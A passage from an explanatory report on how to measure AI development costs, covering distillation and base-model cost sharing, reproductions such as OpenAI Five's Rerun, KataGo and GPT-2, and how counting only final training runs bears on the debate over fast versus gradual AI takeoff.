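| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0% | | |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

The base model could already do most of what s1 could on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The largest gain was on AIME, where s1 solved 17 of the 30 problems, compared with 8 for its base and 18 for its teacher. s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but not in science, and it scored below the full o1.

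Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons, either by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when it tries to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that the link between longer reasoning and better scores came mostly from cutting the model off, which keeps it below its best performance. Models such as R1 learn to reason for longer during reinforcement learning and do better as a result. So s1's $14 run did not reproduce everything the more expensive training achieved.

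s1's paper doesn't report what Alibaba spent on the base model, but Olmo 3.1, which has the same number of parameters, took 1.38 million GPU-hours to train, about 200,000 times as many as s1's run. Gizmodo pointed out that copying an existing model from its outputs is cheap, but training one that extends the frontier probably is not.

### Three rules for a shared cost

Charging s1 for all of Qwen2.5 would be odd, because many other models use it too. DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on R1's 800,000 examples, including one with 32 billion parameters, the same size as s1's base. Accountants face the same problem with any cost that serves several products, and there are three obvious ways to handle it.

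Suppose a company spends $12 million on a base model, then spends $1 million, $2 million and $3 million building products A, B and C on it. The company has spent $18 million in total.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge only the increment | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Charge each product the full past cost | $13 million | $14 million | $15 million | $42 million |
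| Divide the past cost equally | $5 million | $6 million | $7 million | $18 million |

The increment is the easiest to measure, but the $12 million goes uncounted unless the company reports it separately. Charging the full past cost is a sensible way to measure how much the company had to spend before any one product could exist. However, these totals cannot be added together, because the sum would count the base model three times.

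When Denain and Wu estimate a company's total spending on final runs, they count a base model's compute only once, even if the company also released a fine-tuned version of it.

Dividing the cost of the base equally gives the right total, but each product's cost changes when another is released. When A is the company's only product, it is charged for the whole base and costs $13 million. Its cost falls to $7 million when B is released and $5 million when C is. A fourth product would lower it to $4 million, even if A were no cheaper to make. A product's cost therefore can't be settled on its release date, because it depends on how many products are later built on the same base.

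The company could fix the shares in advance by guessing how many products it will build, much as amortised cost spreads a chip's price over its expected life. If it expects four products and builds only two, half of the base model's cost is never charged to any product. The company could also divide the $12 million in proportion to each product's own spending rather than equally, which would lower A's total cost from $5 million to $3 million.

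The coding-tool company Cursor built two models on the same base. In March 2026 it confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a Cursor executive put the base's share of the final model's computing at about a quarter. Composer 2.5 followed two months later, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of its computing. If both percentages count the base in the same way, Composer 2 took about 4 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, and Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 times as much. Both totals include the computing for Kimi K2.5, so adding them would count it twice.

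For R1, the three rules give $294,000, $5.87 million and, if V3 and R1 split V3's cost equally, about $3.1 million. The order of the two models is also not clear-cut, because R1 reused examples from V3's post-training, which had itself used reasoning examples from an earlier R1 model. If each model were charged the other's full cost, the calculation would be circular.

The cost of research is harder to divide than the cost of a base model because any number of later models can benefit from the results. DeepSeek developed the reinforcement-learning method behind R1, group relative policy optimisation, for an earlier project on mathematics. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. By that reasoning, most of R1's research cost should be charged to other developers'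 models, but nobody could have worked out the shares in January 2025.

### Where to stop counting

DeepSeek's method simplified one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and nearly every language model uses a network design that Google researchers published the same year. If each new model were charged for all the earlier work it builds on, its cost would include part of the history of computing.

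One option is to charge a new model for earlier models only if the same company built them. That spending appears in one set of accounts, and the company's managers chose to pay for it. But the new model's cost then depends on who owns the model it was built on. If Alibaba's own staff had carried out s1's 26-minute training run, s1's cost would have included the whole cost of Qwen2.5, adding millions of dollars, even though the training and the resulting model would have been identical.

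Counting the price paid for the earlier model does not solve the problem either. Qwen2.5 was free to download, although Alibaba had paid to develop it. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as part of an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), so Cursor may have paid Moonshot. Even so, a licence fee would not measure what Kimi K2.5 cost to make.

A more workable boundary includes the trained models and generated data that a developer used directly, and leaves out published ideas. Each of those models and datasets has an identifiable maker and took a definite amount of computing to produce, even if the maker keeps the amount secret. A developer that can't price them can still name them, as Muennighoff and colleagues did.

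Even a model's direct inputs can depend on a long chain of earlier models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. The company did its own pre-training but began fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. American officials accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi models on the outputs of Claude and GPT-4o.

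### Distillation leaves a cost with the teacher's developer

Distillation now usually means training a model on text that a stronger model wrote. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the term originally had a narrower meaning, training a student model to match the probabilities that its teacher assigns to possible outputs.

Companies routinely distil their own large models (teachers) into smaller ones (students), and then the same company pays to develop both. When another company owns the teacher, the student's developer pays at most for generating the training text, and the other company pays to develop the teacher. Assigning a share of the teacher's development cost to the student again raises the problem of how to divide it, because the teacher also serves millions of paying customers.

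Text generated by another company's model can be cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused MiniMax of conducting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each produced as much text as the average example in R1's fine-tuning data, about 5,400 tokens, the total would be 70 billion tokens. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $1 million, less than 1% of the $141 million that Denain and Wu used for MiniMax's annual R&D computing. Long inputs could raise the cost considerably, but it would still be a poor guide to what MiniMax would have had to spend without Claude.

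### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that these companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, and concluded that China's efficiency gains had not come from engineering alone.

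The White House joined the accusations in April with a memo that described deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation of that reply, describes it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about K3.

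In September, the FBI and two other American security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of six companies, according to CyberScoop: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China objected the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and described increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

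Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) summarises the agencies' allegation that DeepSeek generated synthetic training data for R1 through an organised distillation campaign, so its claim to have used very little computing power was false. During the *Nature* review, DeepSeek had denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It did acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not added them deliberately. DeepSeek has not published the full training data, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

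Even if the agencies are right about the data, the conclusion about computing does not follow. DeepSeek could have trained on another company's outputs and still used exactly the 147,000 GPU-hours it reported. The $294,000 figure would then be incomplete in one more way.

### How much distillation contributed

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek could have done without a teacher model, because its training used no example solutions. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, could not rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. He told Scientific American that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough without them.

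s1 is evidence for the opposite view, since 1,000 distilled examples nearly doubled its base model's AIME score, but s1 had no further training. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that large developers use distilled examples mainly to start off a new skill, then do a great deal of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. He estimates that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a modest addition to a set of that size, while MiniMax's 13 million could have filled several.

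MiniMax's final run made up a relatively high share of its total development cost. This is loosely consistent with distillation having replaced some of its experiments, but Denain and Wu consider the evidence weak. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned to do that from web text.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, says distillation gives a useful start but is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access to the models they distill from would set labs back temporarily, and would most affect independent labs that lack a large technology company's data.

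The accounts conflict most directly over Kimi K3. The American agencies allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because it came out too late for K3 to be trained on its outputs. He did not rule out an effect from earlier Claude models, and Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges dates from five months before K3's release.

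## Why does repeating a result cost less than reaching it first?

When OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program from scratch on a finished design, the new run used about a fifth as much computing power as the original and produced a stronger player. Much of that saving came from already knowing what to build. Better algorithms and cheaper chips can also reduce the cost of the final run itself for later teams.

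### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI Five learned mainly by playing against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0, in a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 playable characters, or heroes.

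Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that the program had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing by the time of that match, give or take 50. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second:

10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* had used the same unit to chart the growth of training runs. OpenAI Five's total was about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

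The run started on 30 June 2018 and lasted almost ten months, although restarts and returns to earlier versions left only 180 days of training. During that time, the team gave the network new information and new actions, more than tripled its number of parameters, and adapted it to updates from the game's publisher, Valve. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed methods it called surgery to carry the trained network over with little loss of skill. The simplest kind enlarges a network without changing its output for any input. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, and many other attempts failed. It moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before playing OG.

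After the match, the team trained a second program, Rerun, using only the final design and the final version of the game.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 30 June 2018–22 April 2019 | 18 May–12 July 2019 |
| Computing | 770 petaflop/s-days by the OG match | 150 petaflop/s-days |
| Surgeries | Over 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

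Berner and colleagues write that Rerun took two months, but in the same passage they give its end date as 12 June, less than four weeks after it started. The June date is probably a slip, because their appendix gives 12 July, which fits the two-month duration.

Rerun used about 20% of the computing that OpenAI Five did. Matching OpenAI Five would have taken even less, because Rerun had already overtaken it and was still improving when the team stopped training.

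Berner and colleagues explain that they could not have trained Rerun first, because it depended on the final code and game environment, which they developed using lessons from the original run. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days are therefore close to the compute needed to replicate the result, while the original run's 770 include part of the compute used for development. Surgery makes development and training compute hard to separate, because each change to OpenAI Five was both an experiment and a step in training the program that beat OG.

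Surgery also saved a lot of time. If the team had instead retrained for two months after each of twenty changes, the project would have taken 40 months and, at Rerun's rate, used 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. Berner and colleagues call the 40 months a naive comparison, because in practice they would have made fewer changes.

Knowledge explains only part of the fivefold difference. The repeatedly altered network levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, so the surgery itself did some harm. The original run also used up to three times as many machines as Rerun, which allowed larger batches (the game data used for each adjustment to the network). In tests of early training, making the batch eight times larger sped up learning only about 2.5 times. At that rate, Rerun could have finished in five months on an eighth of the machines, using only about 47 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues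 suspected it would have taken longer, because larger batches seemed to help more as the program improved.

### What both totals leave out

The two totals cover only the GPUs that adjusted the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost of running the training system. Another 30% went to GPUs that chose the program's actions, 30% to ordinary processors that ran the games, and 10% to overhead. If both runs divided their spending this way, Rerun's full cost was still about a fifth of the original's.

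The totals also leave out everything before 30 June 2018. Five days earlier, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that OpenAI was training its bots on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. Quartz reported that one version had trained for four weeks, which would be about 172,000 GPU-hours on that hardware. OpenAI had also built a bot for one-on-one games in 2017. That bot's developers wrote the software that connected the training system to Dota 2 and ran the first tests of larger batches.

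Small experiments and false starts are missing as well. For example, the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the program did not learn the new heroes fast enough to reach professional level. OpenAI said that achieving and using such a large scale was "the bulk of our research effort". Rerun reused that work, so the whole project probably cost considerably more than five times as much as repeating its result.

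Rerun had another advantage that an outside team would lack. All seven people credited with running it, testing its components and writing the paper were among the 14 who had developed and trained the original.

### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero

Teams that reproduced AlphaGo Zero had to work from DeepMind's papers, without its code or trained network. Even so, AlphaGo Zero was easier to copy than the first AlphaGo. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) explains that the earlier program needed a large collection of expert games, which outsiders struggled to obtain.

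Facebook's version was ELF OpenGo. In the paper of the same name, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) list several settings that DeepMind had not specified. One controls how much the search explores unfamiliar moves rather than promising ones, and the team ran its own trials to choose a value. In April 2018, six months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Facebook had a prototype that went on to win all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players.

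The team had changed the prototype's code during training, so it could not reproduce its own result. It trained a new model from scratch on 2,000 GPUs for 16 days, and the model reached superhuman strength after nine days. The project timeline in Tian's *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* labels this stage "Reproduce our own progress!"

DeepMind's papers saved Facebook time but did not make the final run smaller. Facebook's ELF OpenGo generated about 20 million training games, four times as many as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, with the same network size and number of simulations per move. Tian and colleagues later judged that half as much training might have produced a similar result. Facebook also had a head start because it had already built a Go program, DarkForest, and reused its game engine.

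A second reproduction, described in *Minigo*, took ten days on 800 Cloud TPUs and played evenly against Leela Zero, a version trained by volunteers. At the 2018 rental price of $6.50 per Cloud TPU-hour, the run would have cost about $1.2 million, which is within the $0.75–3.0 million range estimated above for AlphaGo Zero's shorter run.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, using 1.4 GPU-years compared with ELF OpenGo's 74. Both projects used Nvidia V100 chips, so the fiftyfold difference is not due to hardware.

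Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, measured the contribution of each main technique by removing it from a two-day training run:

| Technique | Increase in training time without it |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so that the program plays more games | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing failed ones from the training target | 1.25 times |
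| Giving each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Adding features and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 times |
| All six multiplied together | 9.1 times |

Predicting ownership shows how such a technique can reduce the computing a program needs. If the program learns only that it lost a game, it has little information about which part of the board caused the loss. Comparing its ownership predictions with the final position shows where it misjudged the board, so it can learn more from each game.

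The six techniques leave a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspected that the short tests underestimated the techniques' value, because several became more useful later in training, and attributed some of the rest to differences in software and infrastructure. KataGo probably also saved some computing by starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages, while ELF OpenGo used its full-sized network throughout.

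KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years cover only its final run. Wu's ten ablation runs lasted about 20 days in total, slightly longer than the final run. Wu also did an earlier one-week run before fixing several major bugs. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, the corrected program overtook that run in just over three days. If all these runs used similar hardware, together they took roughly 3.4 GPU-years, about 2.4 times as much computing as the final run alone. That was still a small fraction of the computing used for ELF OpenGo's final run.

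KataGo needed much more compute to improve beyond ELF OpenGo than to catch up with it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training behind KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times what it took to pass ELF OpenGo.

### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-2 in 2019. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimated that training it cost about $43,000, based on 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. By January 2026, he could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests in about three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

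*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down an earlier part of this fall, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 for Karpathy's 2024 reproduction. It attributes a factor of ten to cheaper hardware, by comparing the peak speed per dollar of an H100 with that of the older TPU. However, the H100 speed it uses is twice the one Denain and Wu use for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on the equivalent H800. The second column below corrects for this:

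| Source of the saving, 2019–2024 | Essay's inputs | With ordinary 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| Fewer operations | 3 times | 3 times |
| Remainder, such as better utilisation | 2.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Total | 74 times | 74 times |

Karpathy's 2024 model needed fewer operations than GPT-2 because it trained on better-filtered text and did not repeat the same text many times. It matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but its training text may have been unusually good preparation for that test.

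The original cost and amount of training are both uncertain, and the essay warns that its inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. The TPU count may be one source of error. If the $8 price covered a four-chip device and OpenAI used 32 single chips, GPT-2 cost only about $11,000 to train, and the lower hardware estimate would leave no remainder to explain.

The cause of the later fall, from $672 in 2024 to $73 in 2026, is clearer. The H100 rents used in the two calculations differ by only about 15%, so most of the saving must have come from better training methods. Karpathy credited many of them to a public competition to train a small model of this kind as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The $73 does not include the contributors' time or their unsuccessful runs.

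### Do followers need fewer experiments?

The comparisons between KataGo and ELF OpenGo, and between the old and new versions of GPT-2, are between final runs, so they measure savings from algorithms, data and hardware. Knowing a working recipe saves money by reducing the number of experiments needed. Among these examples, only OpenAI Five and Rerun directly indicate how much it saves.

A team that needed no experiments would pay only the final-run cost. Knowing the recipe can therefore reduce the cost by at most the ratio of the original project's total cost to its final-run cost, which was 1.6 for SmolLM3 and 5.6 for Olmo 3. Later improvements multiply that saving. Suppose a project spends $100 million on computing, including $10 million on its final run. A second team with the complete recipe could repeat it for $10 million. If that team waited a year and training costs fell fourfold in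 that time, as Amodei guessed, it would pay $2.5 million.

Followers rarely have a leader's complete recipe, but Denain and Wu suggest that they can still learn from publications, rumours, the behaviour of the leader's model, or simply the fact that something is possible. They can also train on the leader's outputs. According to this catch-up hypothesis, followers should need fewer experiments than frontier companies, so final runs should make up a larger share of their R&D computing.

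MiniMax's final-run share fits this prediction and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. More companies would help, but the final-run share is an imperfect test. If a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run, a follower might learn enough to cut its experiments to $30 million and use better algorithms to cut its final run to $3.3 million. The follower would spend a third as much for the same result, but its final-run share would still be 10%. A follower might also spend its savings on original research, which would lower its share even though copying had saved it money. A better test would compare the total cost of reaching the same level of ability, but company accounts don't divide spending that way.

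### Can followers close the gap?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies can compete with leaders that have ten times as much computing power. The gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to invent better methods faster than leaders do. A shortage of chips gives followers a reason to look for efficient designs, and DeepSeek found several. But leaders can afford more experiments and pay researchers more, and some inventions save more computing on larger runs.

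Repeating a result costs less partly because followers can copy the leader's work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing. But a follower still has to work out what the leader did and complete its own training run, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the need for research.

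Distillation helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI guesses that it could reduce computing needs several-fold. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage, but it describes the evidence as limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would let them.

This conclusion is compatible with the large savings for Go and GPT-2, because those teams were reproducing fixed results, which become cheaper to reach as methods and chips improve. A company trying to match the leaders has a target that keeps rising. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models three months after Epoch AI's essay, but this would contradict the argument only if Moonshot had used about a tenth of the leaders' computing.

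## Does counting only the final run make progress look sudden?

Counting only the final run makes progress look sudden if people treat the hours of that run as the time it took to develop the system. It affects trends across several systems much less, unless the balance between experiments and final runs is changing. This matters for a long-running dispute over whether AI will pass human ability abruptly or gradually.

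### Abrupt or gradual

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on a blog how suddenly AI would advance. Hanson expected AI to change the economy over decades through many inventions, much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like ability to far beyond it in between a few hours and a few years, partly because AI systems would help improve themselves. Supporters of this view call such a leap a "foom" or a fast takeoff.

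Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the best-known defender of the gradual view. He predicted that the world economy, which takes about 25 years to double, would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if progress is gradual, governments and developers will see weaker systems first and can prepare. If it is abrupt, they will need working safety methods before they have had a chance to test them. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

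### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, presented DeepMind's Go program as evidence for his side. His argument has four premises:

- **Simplicity.** AlphaGo Zero used one neural network and no handcrafted features, so a better basic design can matter more than a collection of specialised parts.
- **Human knowledge.** The program discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and still became stronger than its predecessors.
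- **A single lab.** DeepMind pulled ahead without needing components from a large market of specialised companies.
- **Speed.** The program became superhuman after three days of self-play. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind had largely stopped competing.

Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains are possible even without AI that improves itself. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

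AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run shows how fast a finished method can learn on a very large cluster, not how fast AI develops. DeepMind had been working on Go for about three years when it submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Yudkowsky compared those three days with the centuries that people took to learn the game. In support, a reader commenting on the post estimated that people had played about 5 trillion games of Go, while AlphaGo Zero had needed about 5 million. Others replied that the number of games is a poor measure because strong players learn mainly from analysis, set problems and discussion. The comparison also counts the time people spent discovering how to play well and how to teach the game, but not the time researchers spent discovering how to train the program.

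The two-year figure is more reliable because it measures the time between public results, which includes the research done in between. But it covers only the last part of a long period of progress. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, 49 years before AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. By 2011, a program called Zen played better than most hobbyists. Programs took decades to reach that level and then passed the best professionals within a few years.

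Counting development time does not affect the simplicity premise, but it weakens the premise about human knowledge, which is true of AlphaGo Zero's training and not of its development. Some of the researchers knew Go well, and the team had learned from earlier versions that trained on human games. DeepMind did take the lead alone, though Facebook had a program that could beat top professionals six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

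### Hanson's reply was about generality

Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He did not object that Yudkowsky had left out development time or cost.

Hanson placed AlphaGo Zero in a long line of simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Computers have had superhuman methods for sorting lists for decades, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions from simple ingredients. But most useful software combines many such tools, and programmers spend much of their effort managing the complexity that results. Hanson therefore expected a better basic design to matter a great deal for one tool and much less for a system that could do almost everything. In his view, one more simple tool was little evidence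 either way, and the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of parts with a single tool, the kind of simplification Hanson thought unlikely to go far. Hanson replied that a day when someone finds a powerful new tool is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but the many days without such a discovery are evidence against it.

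A full account of AlphaGo Zero's cost would not settle this disagreement, because the program would have been equally narrow whatever it cost. Language models are more relevant to Hanson's question because they handle so many kinds of task. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that much of the same reasoning applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had a simple, standard design but beat many specialised systems when given enough computing. A year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else.

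### Who objected to the accounting?

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano observed that a system often goes from very poor to very good within days of training, but he called this jump almost irrelevant to the debate. He thought people should instead ask how much better the finished system was than the best one its developer could have trained six months earlier.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the subject in a written conversation. Christiano proposed measuring progress in Go by how fast playing strength rose with time or with R&D spending. He expected AlphaGo to look unremarkable on the spending measure, because DeepMind had assigned a large team to a problem where individual programmers had previously set the records. Even with that team, he said, the jump equaled only a few years of progress.

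*Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) had already made a similar point, noting that the first AlphaGo used far more hardware and data than earlier programs. It cited the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thought AlphaGo's success was less surprising given the extra hardware, data and effort. Brundage had pointed out that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. He also knew of no earlier Go program built by a team as large as DeepMind's, which had 15 to 20 people.

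There is some evidence that the trend was predictable. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated past progress and predicted superhuman Go in four years, about one year too early. But progress then slowed, so the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Gwern, a commenter quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, made the stronger objection that programs based on tree search alone had stopped improving and never reached champion level, so the trend continued only because someone found a new method.

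A commenter on Yudkowsky's post adjusted AlphaZero's chess victory over Stockfish for hardware, since AlphaZero had used roughly 5,000 times as much processing power. The commenter guessed that Stockfish would gain 20 Elo points each time its computing power doubled, or about 240 points from a 5,000-fold increase. It would then score about 80% against its slower self, slightly better than AlphaZero had scored. The estimate is rough and covers only the computing power used to play the match, not the cost of training.

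In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considered whether AlphaZero broke the trend. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) AI Impacts asked whether anyone had previously put much effort into building one system that could play several games, because a sudden gain on a neglected task is less surprising, but it had not looked into this.

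The same article gives a reason to expect progress per dollar to be smoother than technical progress. Suppose a gun became 100 times more useful once its bullets passed a certain speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly 100 times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in the value buyers got for their money. AI Impacts suggested that nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, with a leap in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness. It described the argument as theoretical.

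Yudkowsky did not dispute that spending might explain AlphaGo, but he doubted that this meant future progress would be gradual, because spending can also jump. One exciting result might persuade a company's board to put $100 million into a method that had received very little. Progress could then be extraordinary per month even if it was ordinary per dollar. Christiano expected AI to attract so much investment that no company could make such a leap on a neglected method. But he accepted that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total R&D went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

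Yudkowsky also argued that a measure of ability can rise smoothly while the effects of that ability change suddenly. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001. Better cost figures wouldn't refute this argument, because it concerns how ability turns into real-world effects, not what the ability cost.

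Neither of them had calculated playing strength per dollar for AlphaGo. Christiano admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened in Go.

### One project on three graphs

How sudden progress looks depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In a hypothetical project, a team builds four game-playing systems over three years. Each final run lasts 100 hours and starts from random play, with a skill of zero.

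| System | Finished in month | Final-run cost | Development cost | Total spent so far | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | $0.4 million | $4 million | $4 million | 1,000 |
| B | 20 | $0.6 million | $6 million | $10 million | 1,600 |
| C | 28 | $1 million | $10 million | $20 million | 2,200 |
| D | 36 | $2 million | $20 million | $40 million | 2,800 |

On a graph of D's final run, skill rises from zero to 2,800 in 100 hours, or 28 points an hour. Before the run ends, skill passes every level the team reached in its first 28 months.

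Skill rises much more slowly when plotted against project months, reaching 2,800 after 36 months. That is an average of 78 points a month, or about 0.11 an hour, so the final-run line is about 263 times as steep. The rise after system A is also steady, at 75 points a month for each new system.

Progress slows down when measured against cumulative spending. The team gained 100 points per million dollars between A and B, 60 between B and C, and only 30 between C and D. Someone who saw only D's final run would conclude that $2 million had bought 2,800 points, or 1,400 per million dollars, when the average across the whole project was 70.

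The same four systems therefore show an explosion, steady progress or diminishing returns, depending on the graph. Because the team used many machines at once in the final run, it took 5% of the money but only 0.4% of the time. Counting only that run thus distorts time more than money (by a factor of 263 compared with 20). With ten times as many machines, the run might have taken 10 hours, making the line ten times steeper without any change in the research.

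AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. By that standard, D is not a jump, because its 2,800 points in month 36 fall exactly on the earlier trend. If D had instead reached 4,000, it would have been 1,200 points above the trend, equal to 16 months of progress. The graph of the final run would look much the same in both cases, with a slope of 40 points an hour instead of 28, so readers couldn't use it to tell an exceptional advance from an ordinary one.

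### When the ratio changes

Final-run costs are less misleading when analysts compare several systems. In the invented project, development cost is always ten times final-run cost, so both rise fivefold from A to D. Someone who knew only the final-run costs would underestimate how much each system cost to develop but would still calculate the growth correctly.

The general rule is short. Let F be the final-run cost, T the whole cost and r the ratio between them, so that T = r × F. For an earlier system 1 and a later system 2:

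T₂ ÷ T₁ = (r₂ ÷ r₁) × (F₂ ÷ F₁)

If r stays the same, the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the two costs grow at the same rate. If r rises, the whole cost grows faster than the final-run cost.

The ratio depends on d, the share of the whole cost that goes to work outside the final run:

r = 1 ÷ (1 − d)

Morrison and colleagues put the share of computing used outside the final run at about 50% for earlier models and 82.2% for Olmo 3. Total computing was therefore about 2 times final-run computing for the earlier models and 5.6 times for Olmo 3. Someone who tracked only final runs would miss this 2.8-fold increase in the ratio. If the earlier share was one-third, as another reading of the evidence suggests, the ratio started at 1.5 and the increase was about 3.7-fold.

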